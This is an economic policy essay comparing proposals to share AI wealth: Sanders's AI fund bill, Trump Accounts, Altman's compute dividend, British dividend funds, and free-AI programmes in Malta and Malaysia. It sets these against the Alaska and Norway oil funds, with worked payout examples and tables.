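A Treasury rule issued on September 30 makes such gifts easier. Donors can deduct the full value of their stock without paying capital gains tax, but the children must keep it for at least five years. Brady warns that families could lose money if that one company's stock falls while they can't sell, whereas an index fund would spread the risk. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's founders was planning a large gift to the accounts, but he didn't name the founder or give an amount.

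Children's accounts leave out adults who may lose work to AI. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes technology shares for adults as well. Each account would start with $1,000 to $5,000 in a technology index fund, according to The News International's *New plan would let Americans share in AI gains through stock accounts* (2026). Giving an account to all of the about 265 million American adults would cost $265 billion to $1.3 trillion.

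### Britain and other countries

Britain can't copy Sanders's tax so easily, because the largest AI developers are American. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne suggests a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would expand the country's existing Sovereign AI Fund. It would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help private companies make money.

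Britain could offer AI companies earlier grid connections in exchange for shares. Another 315 data centre projects had applied for connections by July 2026, and Byrne reports that firms such as Microsoft were receiving connection dates as late as 2033. If an earlier connection is worth £500 million to a company, it could give the state shares worth £200 million and still gain £300 million. This trade should deter investment less than taking the same shares by law. But officials might then favour whichever applicant offered the largest stake over a factory or housing development that needs the power.

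The choice of company would also affect what Britain received. Shares in a British subsidiary wouldn't pay much if its parent moved the profits abroad. A stake in the data centre might pay more if computing hardware earns most of the lasting income, as Growiec and colleagues predict it would under full automation.

Under other British plans, companies would also give something in return for public assets. A July article in LabourList (2026) proposes a National Data Wealth Fund, financed by royalties, revenue sharing and sometimes shares from companies that use public data. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* includes a Citizens' Ownership Fund, to which large AI firms might contribute shares in exchange for access to national computing infrastructure. As of December 2026, all these plans, including Byrne's, remain proposals.

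In March 2025, a few months before he became president of South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested, as a broad aspiration, that if the country created a company as successful as Nvidia, citizens could collectively own 30% of it. He thought the country might then rely less on taxes.

| Plan | Source of money | Division rule | Recipients | Legal protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
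| Altman's American Equity Fund | Yearly tax on companies and land | Equal payments in cash and shares | Adult US citizens | Constitutional limits on the tax rate | Essay |
| Sanders bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | Congress decides; Sanders would start with equal payments | "The American people" | Commission manages the fund; Congress controls payments | Introduced, not law |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | AI companies and possibly other sources | A stake and returns for every citizen | US citizens | Left to lawmakers | Proposal |
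| Reported OpenAI donation | 1–5% of its stock | Undecided | American public | Depends on the agreement | No known deal |
| Trump Accounts | Government, families and donors | Equal federal grants, unequal additions | Eligible US children | Individual ownership | Open |
| Byrne's dividend fund | Gains from projects using public assets | Public shares the gains | People in Britain | Intended as a permanent fund | Proposal |

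### Too much money in one industry

A fund that holds only AI companies could lose much of its value in one crash. If the $7 trillion fund fell by 60%, its payout would shrink to $140 billion, or about $414 per person, in the following full year. The Sanders bill bases the payout on the fund's average value during a single year, so payments would fall soon after a crash.

A five-year average would make the payout fall more gradually, though it wouldn't make the companies any safer. In the first full year after the crash, the formula would allow about $911 per person. But the payout would equal 11% of what remained in the fund, and a fund that couldn't sell shares would struggle to find the cash.

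Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any loss, because the government would receive its shares for free. The government would not lose any purchase money, but people who had come to depend on the payments would still lose income.

OpenAI's proposed fund could reduce its risk by gradually selling donated shares and buying shares in other industries. It would then gain less if AI companies take business from other companies.

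### Owning the companies the government regulates

Cato argues that a government with a large stake can't regulate AI companies impartially. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and each person's yearly payment could fall by about $104. Politicians would then hear objections from voters as well as companies, even if the rule prevented serious harm.

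The government already has a financial interest in company profits through taxes. At the 21% federal tax rate, it receives $21 from each additional $100 of taxable profit. If the public also had a right to half of the after-tax profit, its total claim would rise to $60.50. Public ownership would therefore nearly triple an existing conflict of interest.

A large stake may also give the government an incentive to keep failing AI companies alive, as Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing firm, but Congress could use other public money. AI companies may welcome a smaller government stake because it would create the same incentive. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their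 difficulty making a profit.

Sanders sees the votes that come with publicly owned shares as a remedy for private owners who take dangerous risks. He could be right in some cases, since an ordinary shareholder may oppose a costly safety measure that the commission would support. But the bill also bars the commission from coordinating how rival firms compete. If each company would delay a risky model only if the others did too, the commission might need to coordinate the delay, which the bill forbids.

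Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s, according to a Hoover Institution article on the bill. Congress considered investing Social Security's reserves in private companies, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg feared this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress restricted the reserves to government securities. Canada later took a different approach with its pension fund, which now manages more than C$700 billion. Professional directors set its investment policy, its assets are legally separate from government money, and changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

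Independent managers can make political interference less likely, though voters would still gain from higher profits. Similarly, non-voting shares would keep officials out of company decisions, but the government would still have a financial interest in the share price. Investing the fund broadly reduces that interest in any one industry, which is another advantage of OpenAI's approach over holding only AI stock.

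### The effect on investment

Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that already belonged to the public, whereas Sanders would take a share of existing private companies. Cato and the Hoover Institution both stress this difference. Oil stays in the ground if an investor leaves, but future AI companies depend on investment.

If a tax on existing shares came as a complete surprise and everyone knew it would never happen again, it wouldn't change the expected profit on a new investment. Neither condition holds for the Sanders bill, which would tax future companies as soon as their yearly AI receipts passed $200 million. Suppose an investor is considering putting $100 million into a start-up, with a 10% chance that the stake will become worth $1.5 billion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. The stake's expected value is $150 million without the tax, but only $75 million if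 the tax would take half of a successful stake. The investor would probably put the money elsewhere.

The threshold also encourages companies to stay small. If a company is worth $4 billion when its receipts are just below $200 million, crossing the threshold costs its owners $2 billion. The bill adds together commonly controlled businesses, so splitting the company wouldn't necessarily avoid the tax. A levy whose rate rose gradually, like the brackets in the Windfall Clause, would remove the jump.

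Some critics expect companies to move abroad, according to The Center Square. To prevent this, the bill would treat a relocated company as American if its owners before the move still hold most of it, or if it keeps its management and much of its business in the United States. A company that fails to pay in full would owe a penalty based on a 60% stake instead of 50%. These rules should make it harder for existing companies to avoid the bill by moving, but entrepreneurs could still start new companies abroad.

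The tax wouldn't take a company's existing cash, and some investors would stay. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about $93.5 billion in 2026, which suggests how much people will pay for a chance at AI profits. But the listing took place without the Sanders tax, so it doesn't show that investors would accept a tax that large. A smaller, predictable tax would be less likely to stop worthwhile projects. With a 5% tax, the start-up investor in the example would still expect $142.5 million.

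Sweden came close to testing a compulsory transfer of shares. In the 1970s the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds controlled by workers. Sweden introduced a much milder system in 1984, which bought shares with taxes on profits and payrolls. A new government abolished it after the 1991 election. Since companies never had to issue the shares Meidner wanted, Sweden's experience doesn't show how much this would have reduced investment.

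### People outside the country

The Sanders bill starts from the claim that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but the money would go to Americans. If the United States shared the fund's projected $350 billion equally with everyone in the world, each person would get about $42 a year. The same money would nearly cover the $360 billion in targeted cash transfers needed to come close to ending extreme poverty, a figure implied by Sahoo and colleagues' estimate.

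Supporters can answer that the US government has special duties to its citizens and that other countries can set up their own funds. But special duties to citizens are a weaker defence when the stated reason for the fund is humanity's common knowledge, and a country with few AI companies has little to put in a fund of its own. Britain may be able to trade access to electricity and data for shares, but a poorer country may have too little electricity and too small a market to bargain with. Congress could reserve part of the payout for a global floor, but payments at home would then be smaller.

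### What polls can tell

A majority of American workers support some form of AI investment fund or dividend, according to the Hoover Institution's article. Without the exact question or sample size, this is weak evidence of support for any particular plan. People might answer differently if the question mentioned taking half of a company or giving them $1,000.

Byrne cites May 2026 polling by the Policy Institute at King's College London, which found that 69% of the British public worried about the economic consequences of AI-related job losses. It also found that 65% thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expected society to share them fairly. These answers may help explain the interest in a dividend, but people who distrust large companies could also prefer higher taxes, stricter regulation or better public services.

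## Dividends paid in computing power

Sam Altman's 2021 plan would have paid citizens in cash and shares. In May 2024 he suggested paying them in computing power, or "compute". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him wondering on a podcast whether "Universal Basic Compute" might suit the future better than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

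Altman has changed the details since. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" but thought that making AI much cheaper might have the same effect. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, summarises a July 2025 version in which every person would get an equal share of some of the world's AI capacity to use, sell or pool with others. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes the amount as "one trillion tokens" each. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token.

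At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an allotment of a trillion tokens would be worth $1 million, and giving one to each of eight billion people would cost about 67 times the world's yearly output. For the total to come to 1% of world output, the price would have to fall to about $0.00015 per million tokens, making each allotment worth $150.

By 2026 Altman was less specific. In an interview that Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates to April 30, he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes his alternative as "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

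### Three versions

A compute dividend could give each person a fixed amount of AI use, which is a floor on access, or a fixed fraction of total computing capacity, which is an equal share. The government could instead tax computing power and pay people cash.

Suppose a country of one million people has AI firms that can supply a billion units of AI use in the first year, at $1 a unit. Capacity then doubles every year while the price halves. The first version gives each person 100 units a year, the second divides 10% of capacity equally, and the third divides the revenue from a 10% tax on AI sales. The table assumes that firms sell all their capacity and that neither the handouts nor the tax changes the price.

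| Year | Price of a unit | Fixed quantity | Fixed fraction | Cash from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 100 units, worth $100 | 100 units, worth $100 | $100, buys 100 units |
| 2 | $0.50 | 100 units, worth $50 | 200 units, worth $100 | $100, buys 200 units |
| 3 | $0.25 | 100 units, worth $25 | 400 units, worth $100 | $100, buys 400 units |
| 4 | $0.125 | 100 units, worth $12.50 | 800 units, worth $100 | $100, buys 800 units |
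| 5 | $0.0625 | 100 units, worth $6.25 | 1,600 units, worth $100 | $100, buys 1,600 units |

The fixed quantity always provides the same amount of use, but by year 11 it is worth about 10 cents. The other two versions are equal in value every year, and would be at any price. If N people equally share a fraction s of capacity Q, and a unit costs P, each person's share is worth sPQ/N. A tax at rate s on sales of PQ raises sPQ, or the same sPQ/N per person.

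Altman wants people to have a stake that grows with the technology. In this example, someone with a fixed fraction can do 16 times as much with AI in year 5 as in year 1, but the fraction's money value stays the same, so it covers no more rent. The money value rises only if total spending on AI rises. If the price fell by a quarter each year instead of half, both the fraction and the cash payment would be worth about $506 in year 5.

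A tax of 10 cents per unit would instead pay $100 per person in year 1 and $200 in year 2 if sales kept doubling, but by year 5 the tax would be higher than the unit's price.

Free units also cost money to produce. If electricity, staff and worn-out chips use up 60% of an AI firm's revenue, giving away 10% of its capacity cuts its profit by 25%. Unless the government paid for the units, the firm would have to accept the lower profit or charge its other customers more.

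### Cash from machines

The permit auctions that Growiec and colleagues discuss belong with the cash version, because people would receive the proceeds rather than computing power. The idea comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, countries would restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much computing hardware it could build. Companies could trade their permits.

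Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income that rises with permit revenue. A permit would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because a company would have to pay for it before building anything.

Charging for permits up front would also make the dividend less steady than a yearly tax would. Suppose a permit for a chip costs $5,000 and the chip lasts five years. Ignoring interest, the company pays as much as it would under a tax of $1,000 a year. If companies then build half as many chips, permit revenue halves immediately, although the chips they already own are still earning money. Revenue from a yearly tax on all working chips would fall more slowly.

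Taxing hardware also has an advantage over taxing AI sales, the simple method in the table. Growiec and colleagues note that AI firms can probably manipulate the price of their software more easily than the rental price of capital. For instance, a firm might sell AI cheaply to its own subsidiary to reduce the value of its taxable sales. Governments could instead tax the electricity the hardware uses, since meters already record it.

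*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate levy on the value that AI and robots add at each firm, after running costs. The rate would rise when a firm replaced workers and fall when it retrained them. Part of the revenue would go into a public fund that paid an equal cash dividend, among other things. Officials would have to work out how much people and machines each contributed to a joint project, which is far harder than counting chips. The paper illustrates the scheme with a logistics example and outlines how to test it, but doesn't show that the measurements would work in practice.

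### Protection against price rises

Altman expects AI companies to charge people for AI by how much they use, as electricity companies do. According to dev.ua, he has said the price would then depend on how much computing power is available, and that a shortage could make AI more expensive.

Suppose a shortage in year 1 of the example halves capacity and the price rises from $1 to $4 a unit. A fixed cash payment of $100 now buys only 25 units. Someone with a fixed quantity still has 100 units, now worth $400. But supplying everyone takes 20% of capacity instead of 10%, which leaves less for hospitals and businesses. Someone with a fixed fraction has 50 units, worth $200. The tax-funded payment also rises to $200 and buys 50 units, provided the government pays it straight away rather than basing it on last year's sales.

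Payment in compute protects people better than fixed cash does, but a fixed fraction of compute protects them no better than cash linked to AI sales. Only a fixed quantity of compute guarantees people the same use, as long as suppliers can deliver it.

The price of a given level of AI has so far fallen about tenfold a year, according to a passage of Altman's "Three Observations" that Willison reproduces. Altman says the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A fixed allotment of tokens worth $100 at the start of that period would have been worth about 67 cents at the end, though the recipient could still have used as much AI as before.

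### Access to a useful tool

A compute dividend could also help people earn a living. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2026 policy paper treats access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, on a par with literacy or electricity. In a passage quoted by Noema, the paper says that participation should depend on access to "useful, affordable" AI, not on having the most powerful models. This argument supports a modest floor on access but gives no reason to divide up a tenth of the world's capacity.

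The value of the access depends on the person. A bookkeeper with a laptop and clients might use $100 worth of AI to earn an extra $300, while a farm labourer without an internet connection might have no use for it.

The value of a dividend paid in computing power also depends on how capable AI becomes. While AI remains a tool, a person using it can produce more than either could alone. Under full automation, a company can do at least as much with the same computing power as a person can, so the person's share is worth only what it sells for. Access to AI is therefore most useful while people can still earn wages, and offers little advantage over cash once they can't.

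### The case for cash

Economists usually prefer cash to payment in kind because people can spend cash on whatever they need, whether that is AI or shoes. Payment in compute is as good as cash only for people who would have bought at least that much compute anyway, or who can resell it at full price.

If someone with 100 units worth $1 each wants only 10 and sells the rest to a broker at 20% below the market price, they end up with $10 worth of AI and $72 in cash. The government has spent $100 to provide $82 of value. Selling would also take time and some knowledge of the market, which would be hardest for poor people.

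Many poor recipients would probably sell their computing power as soon as they could, particularly if the scheme covered the whole world. They would be selling reasonably, since they need food more urgently than computing power. But chip time can't be stored, so they would have to accept whatever buyers offered before it expired. The main buyers might be the AI companies themselves. A government could offer to buy back unused units at the market price, but the scheme would then in effect pay a cash dividend to everyone who accepted.

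Selling this year's units is much less harmful than selling the right to all future ones. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply. People who sell a year's allotment of compute still get another the next year. Growiec and colleagues suggest that nobody should be allowed to transfer their holding of universal basic capital. That rule would therefore suit the lifelong right to compute but needn't apply to each year's units.

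Aid in kind can lower prices. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, found that food was cheaper in Mexican villages where the government delivered food than in villages where it paid cash. But those deliveries added to the local supply. A compute dividend would lower prices only if the government also paid for new data centres, because a dividend taken from existing capacity adds nothing to the supply of compute.

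### Choosing a unit

A promise of a fixed quantity of computing power needs a unit. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a small model costs much less to produce than one from a large model, and two models may need very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. If the law promised a million tokens without naming a model, a company could supply them from its cheapest one. If the law named a particular model, such as GPT-7, that model would soon be obsolete.

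Hours of chip time have a similar problem, because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one. The government could instead promise a list of completed tasks, such as a tax return or a translated letter, but it would need to keep updating the list and check the quality of the work.

A fixed fraction avoids some of this, since 10% of capacity is 10% whatever the chips can do. Somebody must still measure total capacity and decide whether a company's private research counts. If it doesn't, the company can shrink the public's share by reserving more of its machines for that research. A cash payment avoids having to decide which model or chip people receive, but the government still needs something it can measure and tax.

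### Dependence on the companies

According to Slashdot's transcript, Altman said that people with a slice of compute would "own part of" the productivity. Under most versions of the idea, they would have a claim on a service but no vote in the company that provides it. The company would decide which model they used, what the model refused to do and whose account to suspend. Someone who lost an account could lose an income as well as a tool for earning money.

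Weeks warns that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency", and prefers public legislation and progressive taxation. A Slashdot commenter also questioned the motives behind the proposal, comparing it to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy its products. OpenAI would gain if a government guaranteed demand for its services. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a good reason to let people redeem their units with any supplier that meets a public standard, and to give them a right of appeal before a supplier can cut them off. Neither measure would help much if only one or two companies had models worth using.

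### Free AI in Malta and Malaysia

Malta has come closest to giving its residents AI as a public benefit. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 16 that it would work with the government to bring ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, to all citizens, and described intelligence as a "global utility". The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) says the programme is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over and also includes Microsoft 365 Copilot.

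People must complete three modules of an online course on using AI to get the licence. It is free for 12 months, according to the *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* page of MDIA, the state agency that runs the programme. The agency can revoke the licence and has no duty to renew it. Recipients may not sell it, rent it out or give it away.

heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free* gives the normal price of ChatGPT Plus as €23 a month, so the benefit is worth up to €276. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 people registered and started in the first seven weeks. About 32,000 have since finished the course, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. That is roughly one in 18 of Malta's 570,000 or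 so residents, some of whom are too young to join.

Malaysia's offer is smaller relative to its population. The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has promised free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30. The country has several million people in that age group, so most of them will not get one.

Neither programme is a compute dividend in Altman's sense. A Maltese resident who would rather have the €276 can't take the cash instead, and someone who never takes the course receives nothing. The subscription doesn't grow with the world's computing capacity, and it is only a temporary floor on access, since the government hasn't promised a second year. But the ban on resale avoids the rush to sell that a tradable dividend might cause, and the course may help people who wouldn't otherwise know what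 to do with the tool.

It is hard to judge whether Malta is getting good value. At the retail price, a year of ChatGPT Plus for 32,000 people would cost about €8.8 million, but the government may be paying much less. Illum reports that the government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI because the contents are commercially sensitive, though a minister said that an opposition member of parliament could see it in confidence.

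## How Alaska and Norway pay out their oil wealth

For decades, Alaska and Norway have collected money from a public resource, invested it, and spent part of the fund's value each year, as most AI plans propose to do. Most of what Alaska's fund now pays out goes to the state budget, and nobody in Norway has a personal claim on the country's fund. Even so, people often treat Alaska as the model of an equal share and Norway as the model of a floor.

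### What goes into Alaska's fund

Alaska owns the land above its largest oil fields, so companies pay it a royalty, a share of the value of the oil they extract there. The state constitution requires at least 25% of this money and some related payments to go into the Permanent Fund. State law raises the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. If a field produces $1 billion of oil and the royalty is 12.5%, the state receives $125 million. It must save at least $31.25 million under an older lease, or $62.5 million under a newer one. The state can spend the rest, along with what it collects in oil taxes.

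The deposits go into the principal, which the legislature may not spend. The fund's interest, rent, dividends and profits from selling investments go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority.

The whole fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the corporation's 2026 annual report, as cited in Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). That is about $124,000 per resident. The principal held $73.8 billion, including $14.4 billion of gains on investments the fund had not yet sold, and the reserve held $18.1 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

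New oil money now contributes little to the fund's growth. Royalty deposits came to $535 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, while the fund's investments returned 12.42%. Based on asset values in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*, about 35% of the portfolio is in publicly traded shares, 20% in bonds and 16% in private companies. Most of the rest is in property, infrastructure, private lending and hedge-fund strategies.

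Realised gains leave the principal, so inflation would erode it without yearly transfers from the reserve. The legislature is supposed to make these transfers, but it moved nothing in fiscal year 2026, when the annual report estimated that $1.6 billion was needed. That money is still in the fund, but legislators can spend it while it is in the reserve.

### The original dividend formula

Alaska paid its first dividend in 1982 and soon adopted a formula based on the fund's realised income. The state adds up that income over the last five fiscal years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of the result for dividends. This amount is slightly more than half of an average year's income. After some deductions, the state divides it equally among eligible residents, including children.

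Suppose the fund earns $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion, $5 billion and $6 billion in successive years, and 600,000 people qualify. The five-year total is $20 billion, 21% of it is $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each. If the fund earns nothing the next year, the five-year total falls only to $18 billion and the dividend to $3,150. The formula pays out 52.5% of average annual income over the five years. Paying out 52.5% of the latest year's income instead would have given each person $5,250 in the first of these two years and nothing in the second.

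The formula counts a gain only when the fund sells the investment, so two funds with identical portfolios could owe different dividends if one sold its shares this year and the other kept them.

The formula is still in state law, but since 2016 elected officials have set the amount through the annual budget, usually well below what the formula would pay. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, estimates that the formula would have paid about $2,910 per person in 2019, when the state paid $1,606.

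### The 5% draw

In 2018 Alaska's legislature capped the total annual draw from the fund at 5% of its average market value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the rule's first three years, the cap was 5.25%.

For fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026, the calculation uses the fund's values from 2021 to 2025. They average $79.9 billion, so the draw is $4.0 billion. Because the calculation leaves out the most recent year, legislators know the figure well before they write the budget. Leaving that year out also makes the draw smaller when the fund is growing. The $4.0 billion is only about 4.3% of the fund's value in June 2026.

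Suppose the fund then lost 30% of its value, falling to about $64 billion by June 2027, and stayed there. The draw for fiscal year 2028, about $4.1 billion, wouldn't change because its calculation wouldn't yet include the crash year. The next draw would still be close to $4.0 billion, or 6.2% of the smaller fund. Draws would then decline gradually, reaching $3.2 billion only in fiscal year 2033.

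Having two accounts creates a further problem because the state can draw only from the earnings reserve. After the 2027 draw was set aside, the reserve held $10.6 billion in realised earnings, enough for about two and a half more years of draws if the fund earned nothing new. Some interest and dividends would keep arriving, but the state could still run out of spendable money while tens of billions of dollars remained in the principal. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's trustees want to merge the accounts and write a limit on the draw into the constitution, as the corporation's *49 Forward* (2025) recommends.

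### Where Alaska's money goes

The 5% rule applies to the total draw and doesn't specify how much of it must go to dividends. The whole $3.8 billion draw for fiscal year 2026 went to the state's general fund, where it made up about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could use for any purpose. Dividing the draw equally among all residents would have given each about $5,100. The actual dividend that year was $1,000 per recipient, and dividends used a little under a fifth of the draw.

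The other four-fifths helped pay for schools, health care, prisons and the rest of state government. Until fiscal year 2018, almost all the money withdrawn from the fund went to dividends, $24.4 billion in all. Since then Alaska's arrangement has been closer to Norway's, though it still pays residents a modest equal share.

Unlike Norway, Alaska has no personal income tax and no statewide sales tax. When the fund pays for a school, part of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have been taxed to pay for it. Under an income tax, those would mostly have been people with high incomes. A lawyer in Anchorage may therefore gain more from the fund than the $1,000 dividend suggests, while someone too poor to owe much income tax gains mainly from the dividend and public services.

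### What goes into Norway's fund

Norway saves far more of its oil revenue than Alaska does. Companies pay a combined tax rate of 78% on petroleum profits, and the state also owns stakes in many fields and two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. All the state's net revenue from these sources goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. The central bank manages the fund through a separate unit, Norges Bank Investment Management.

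Parliament then transfers enough money out of the fund each year to cover the gap between government spending and non-oil revenue. If the state collects NOK 650 billion from petroleum and needs NOK 580 billion to cover the gap, the fund grows by NOK 70 billion before investment returns.

Norway's oil fund was worth NOK 22,683 billion on June 30, 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026). That is roughly NOK 4 million for each of the country's about 5.6 million people, or $400,000 at ten kroner to the dollar. The fund held 72.1% of its value in shares and 25.8% in bonds and similar investments, with small amounts in property and renewable energy.

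The fund invests only outside Norway. Spending or investing all the oil money at home would push up wages and the krone, which would make it harder for other Norwegian industries to export. Investing abroad also means a slump in Norway's economy doesn't necessarily hit the fund. But it exposes Norwegians to changes in exchange rates, and a stronger krone took NOK 427 billion off the fund's value in the first half of 2026.

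Investment returns have contributed much more to Norway's fund than oil money has. According to NRK (2026), the government has put in NOK 6,285 billion since 1996, and the fund has earned NOK 15,120 billion after management costs. The remainder comes from currency movements. The fund's five largest holdings are now Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, so Norwegians already own part of any AI windfall that reaches shareholders. Norway bought this stake on the open market with oil money, which a country without a resource to sell would find hard to copy.

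### Norway's fiscal rule

Since 2001, a fiscal rule has tied withdrawals from Norway's oil fund to its expected return after inflation. Politicians originally estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. If the fund earns 3% above inflation and the government spends 3%, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. Vigsnæs and Tjoflot (2026) quote the fund's deputy head, Trond Grande, making the same point about how the fund can last forever in *Meir og meir pengar i statsbudsjettet kjem frå oljefondet*.

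The 3% is a long-run guide, so the government may spend more in a recession and should spend less in good times. It measures its use of the fund by what the non-oil deficit would be in a year of normal economic activity, so a temporary fall in tax revenue is not counted as a decision to spend more. The actual transfer from the fund still has to cover the actual deficit.

In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the Norwegian government proposed spending NOK 579.4 billion from its oil fund that year, which it put at 2.8% of the fund and 26.8% of budget expenditure. The revised budget kept the amount at NOK 579 billion, but this was only 2.7% of the fund because the fund had grown. Vigsnæs and Tjoflot note that Norway also used 2.7% in 2016, which was NOK 290 billion in today's prices, about half the 2026 amount.

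In October, the Norwegian government asked to spend NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget agreement in November added NOK 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

Changes in the fund's market value during 2026 show why a government would rather not tie household payments directly to it. The fund was worth NOK 19,998 billion at the end of March, after war with Iran hit share prices. It recovered to NOK 22,683 billion at mid-year, then slipped to NOK 22,014 billion by the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Dividing 3% of the fund equally would have given each person about NOK 107,000 in March, NOK 121,000 in June and NOK 117,000 in September, while planned budget spending hardly changed.

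### Why Norwegians get no dividend

Nobody in Norway receives a personal payment from the oil fund. The NOK 579 billion from the fund for 2026 went into the general budget along with tax revenue. Divided equally, it would have given each resident about NOK 103,000. The budget pays for hospitals, pensions, benefits, roads, defence and foreign aid, and it supports the municipalities that run schools and care homes. Despite its name, the Government Pension Fund Global contains no pension accounts, and no pensioner can claim a part of it.

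Norway's floor comes from separate welfare laws. The National Insurance scheme covers old age, disability, illness and unemployment. It sets minimum pensions for people who earned little, with the full amount depending on how long they have lived in Norway. Many other benefits depend on previous wages, so they protect against a fall in income as well as poverty. People with no other way to support themselves can apply to their municipality for social assistance. The state publishes recommended rates, but municipalities decide what each household receives, so the lowest part of the floor is less exact than a fixed guaranteed income.

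Norway also pays a universal child benefit, which is the same for rich and poor families. Parliament sets the amount, and it doesn't rise or fall with the oil fund.

Taxes and other non-oil revenue cover nearly three-quarters of Norway's budget. If the fund lost 30% of its mid-year value, 3% of what remained would be NOK 476 billion, about NOK 103 billion less than the government plans to spend from the fund in 2026. That shortfall is close to 5% of the whole budget. The government would have to raise taxes or cut spending over several years, but a disabled worker's benefit wouldn't fall automatically.

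| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Value on June 30, 2026 | $91.9 billion | NOK 22,683 billion |
| Value per resident | About $124,000 | About NOK 4 million |
| Money paid in | At least 25% of mineral royalties | All net state petroleum revenue |
| Limit on spending | 5% of a five-year average | About 3% of the fund over time |
| Payout for 2026 | $3.8 billion | NOK 579 billion |
| Payout per resident if shared equally | About $5,100 | About NOK 103,000 |
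| Actual personal payment | $1,000 in 2025 | None |

### A 3% or a 5% payout

The two payout rates reflect different expectations about investment returns. Alaska's fund aims to earn 5% a year above inflation, partly by holding more private investments, and can sustain a 5% draw if it succeeds. If it earned only 4% above inflation and paid out 5% of its current value each year, it would lose about 40% of its purchasing power in 50 years without new deposits. Norway's rule assumes a lower return, so its fund can earn less than Alaska's without losing purchasing power.

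Paying out 3% a year instead of 5% would reduce the yearly payout from the national AI fund in Sanders's bill from $350 billion to $210 billion, or about $620 per person. After paying for a floor at the poverty line, the government would have almost nothing left for equal shares.

### Alaska's dividend and poverty

Researchers can't measure the dividend's effect on poverty from official poverty rates alone, because the Census Bureau's surveys miss much of it. For example, they don't record income for children under 15, although each eligible child receives a full dividend. In "Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples" (2018), the economist Matthew Berman corrected for this by rebuilding family incomes from household records, then compared poverty with and without the dividend.

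Berman found that about 22% of rural Alaska Natives were poor from 2011 to 2015, and that about 28% would have been poor without the dividend. The dividend therefore lifted roughly one in five of those who would otherwise have been poor above the poverty line. The effect was larger for children and elders than for rural Alaska Natives as a whole.

Children gain more partly because equal payments favour large households. But over the longer period Berman studied, the poverty rate among rural Native children rose despite the dividend. It fell among elders, who also receive other regular payments, many of them funded by natural resources. The dividend's effect on poverty shrank over time.

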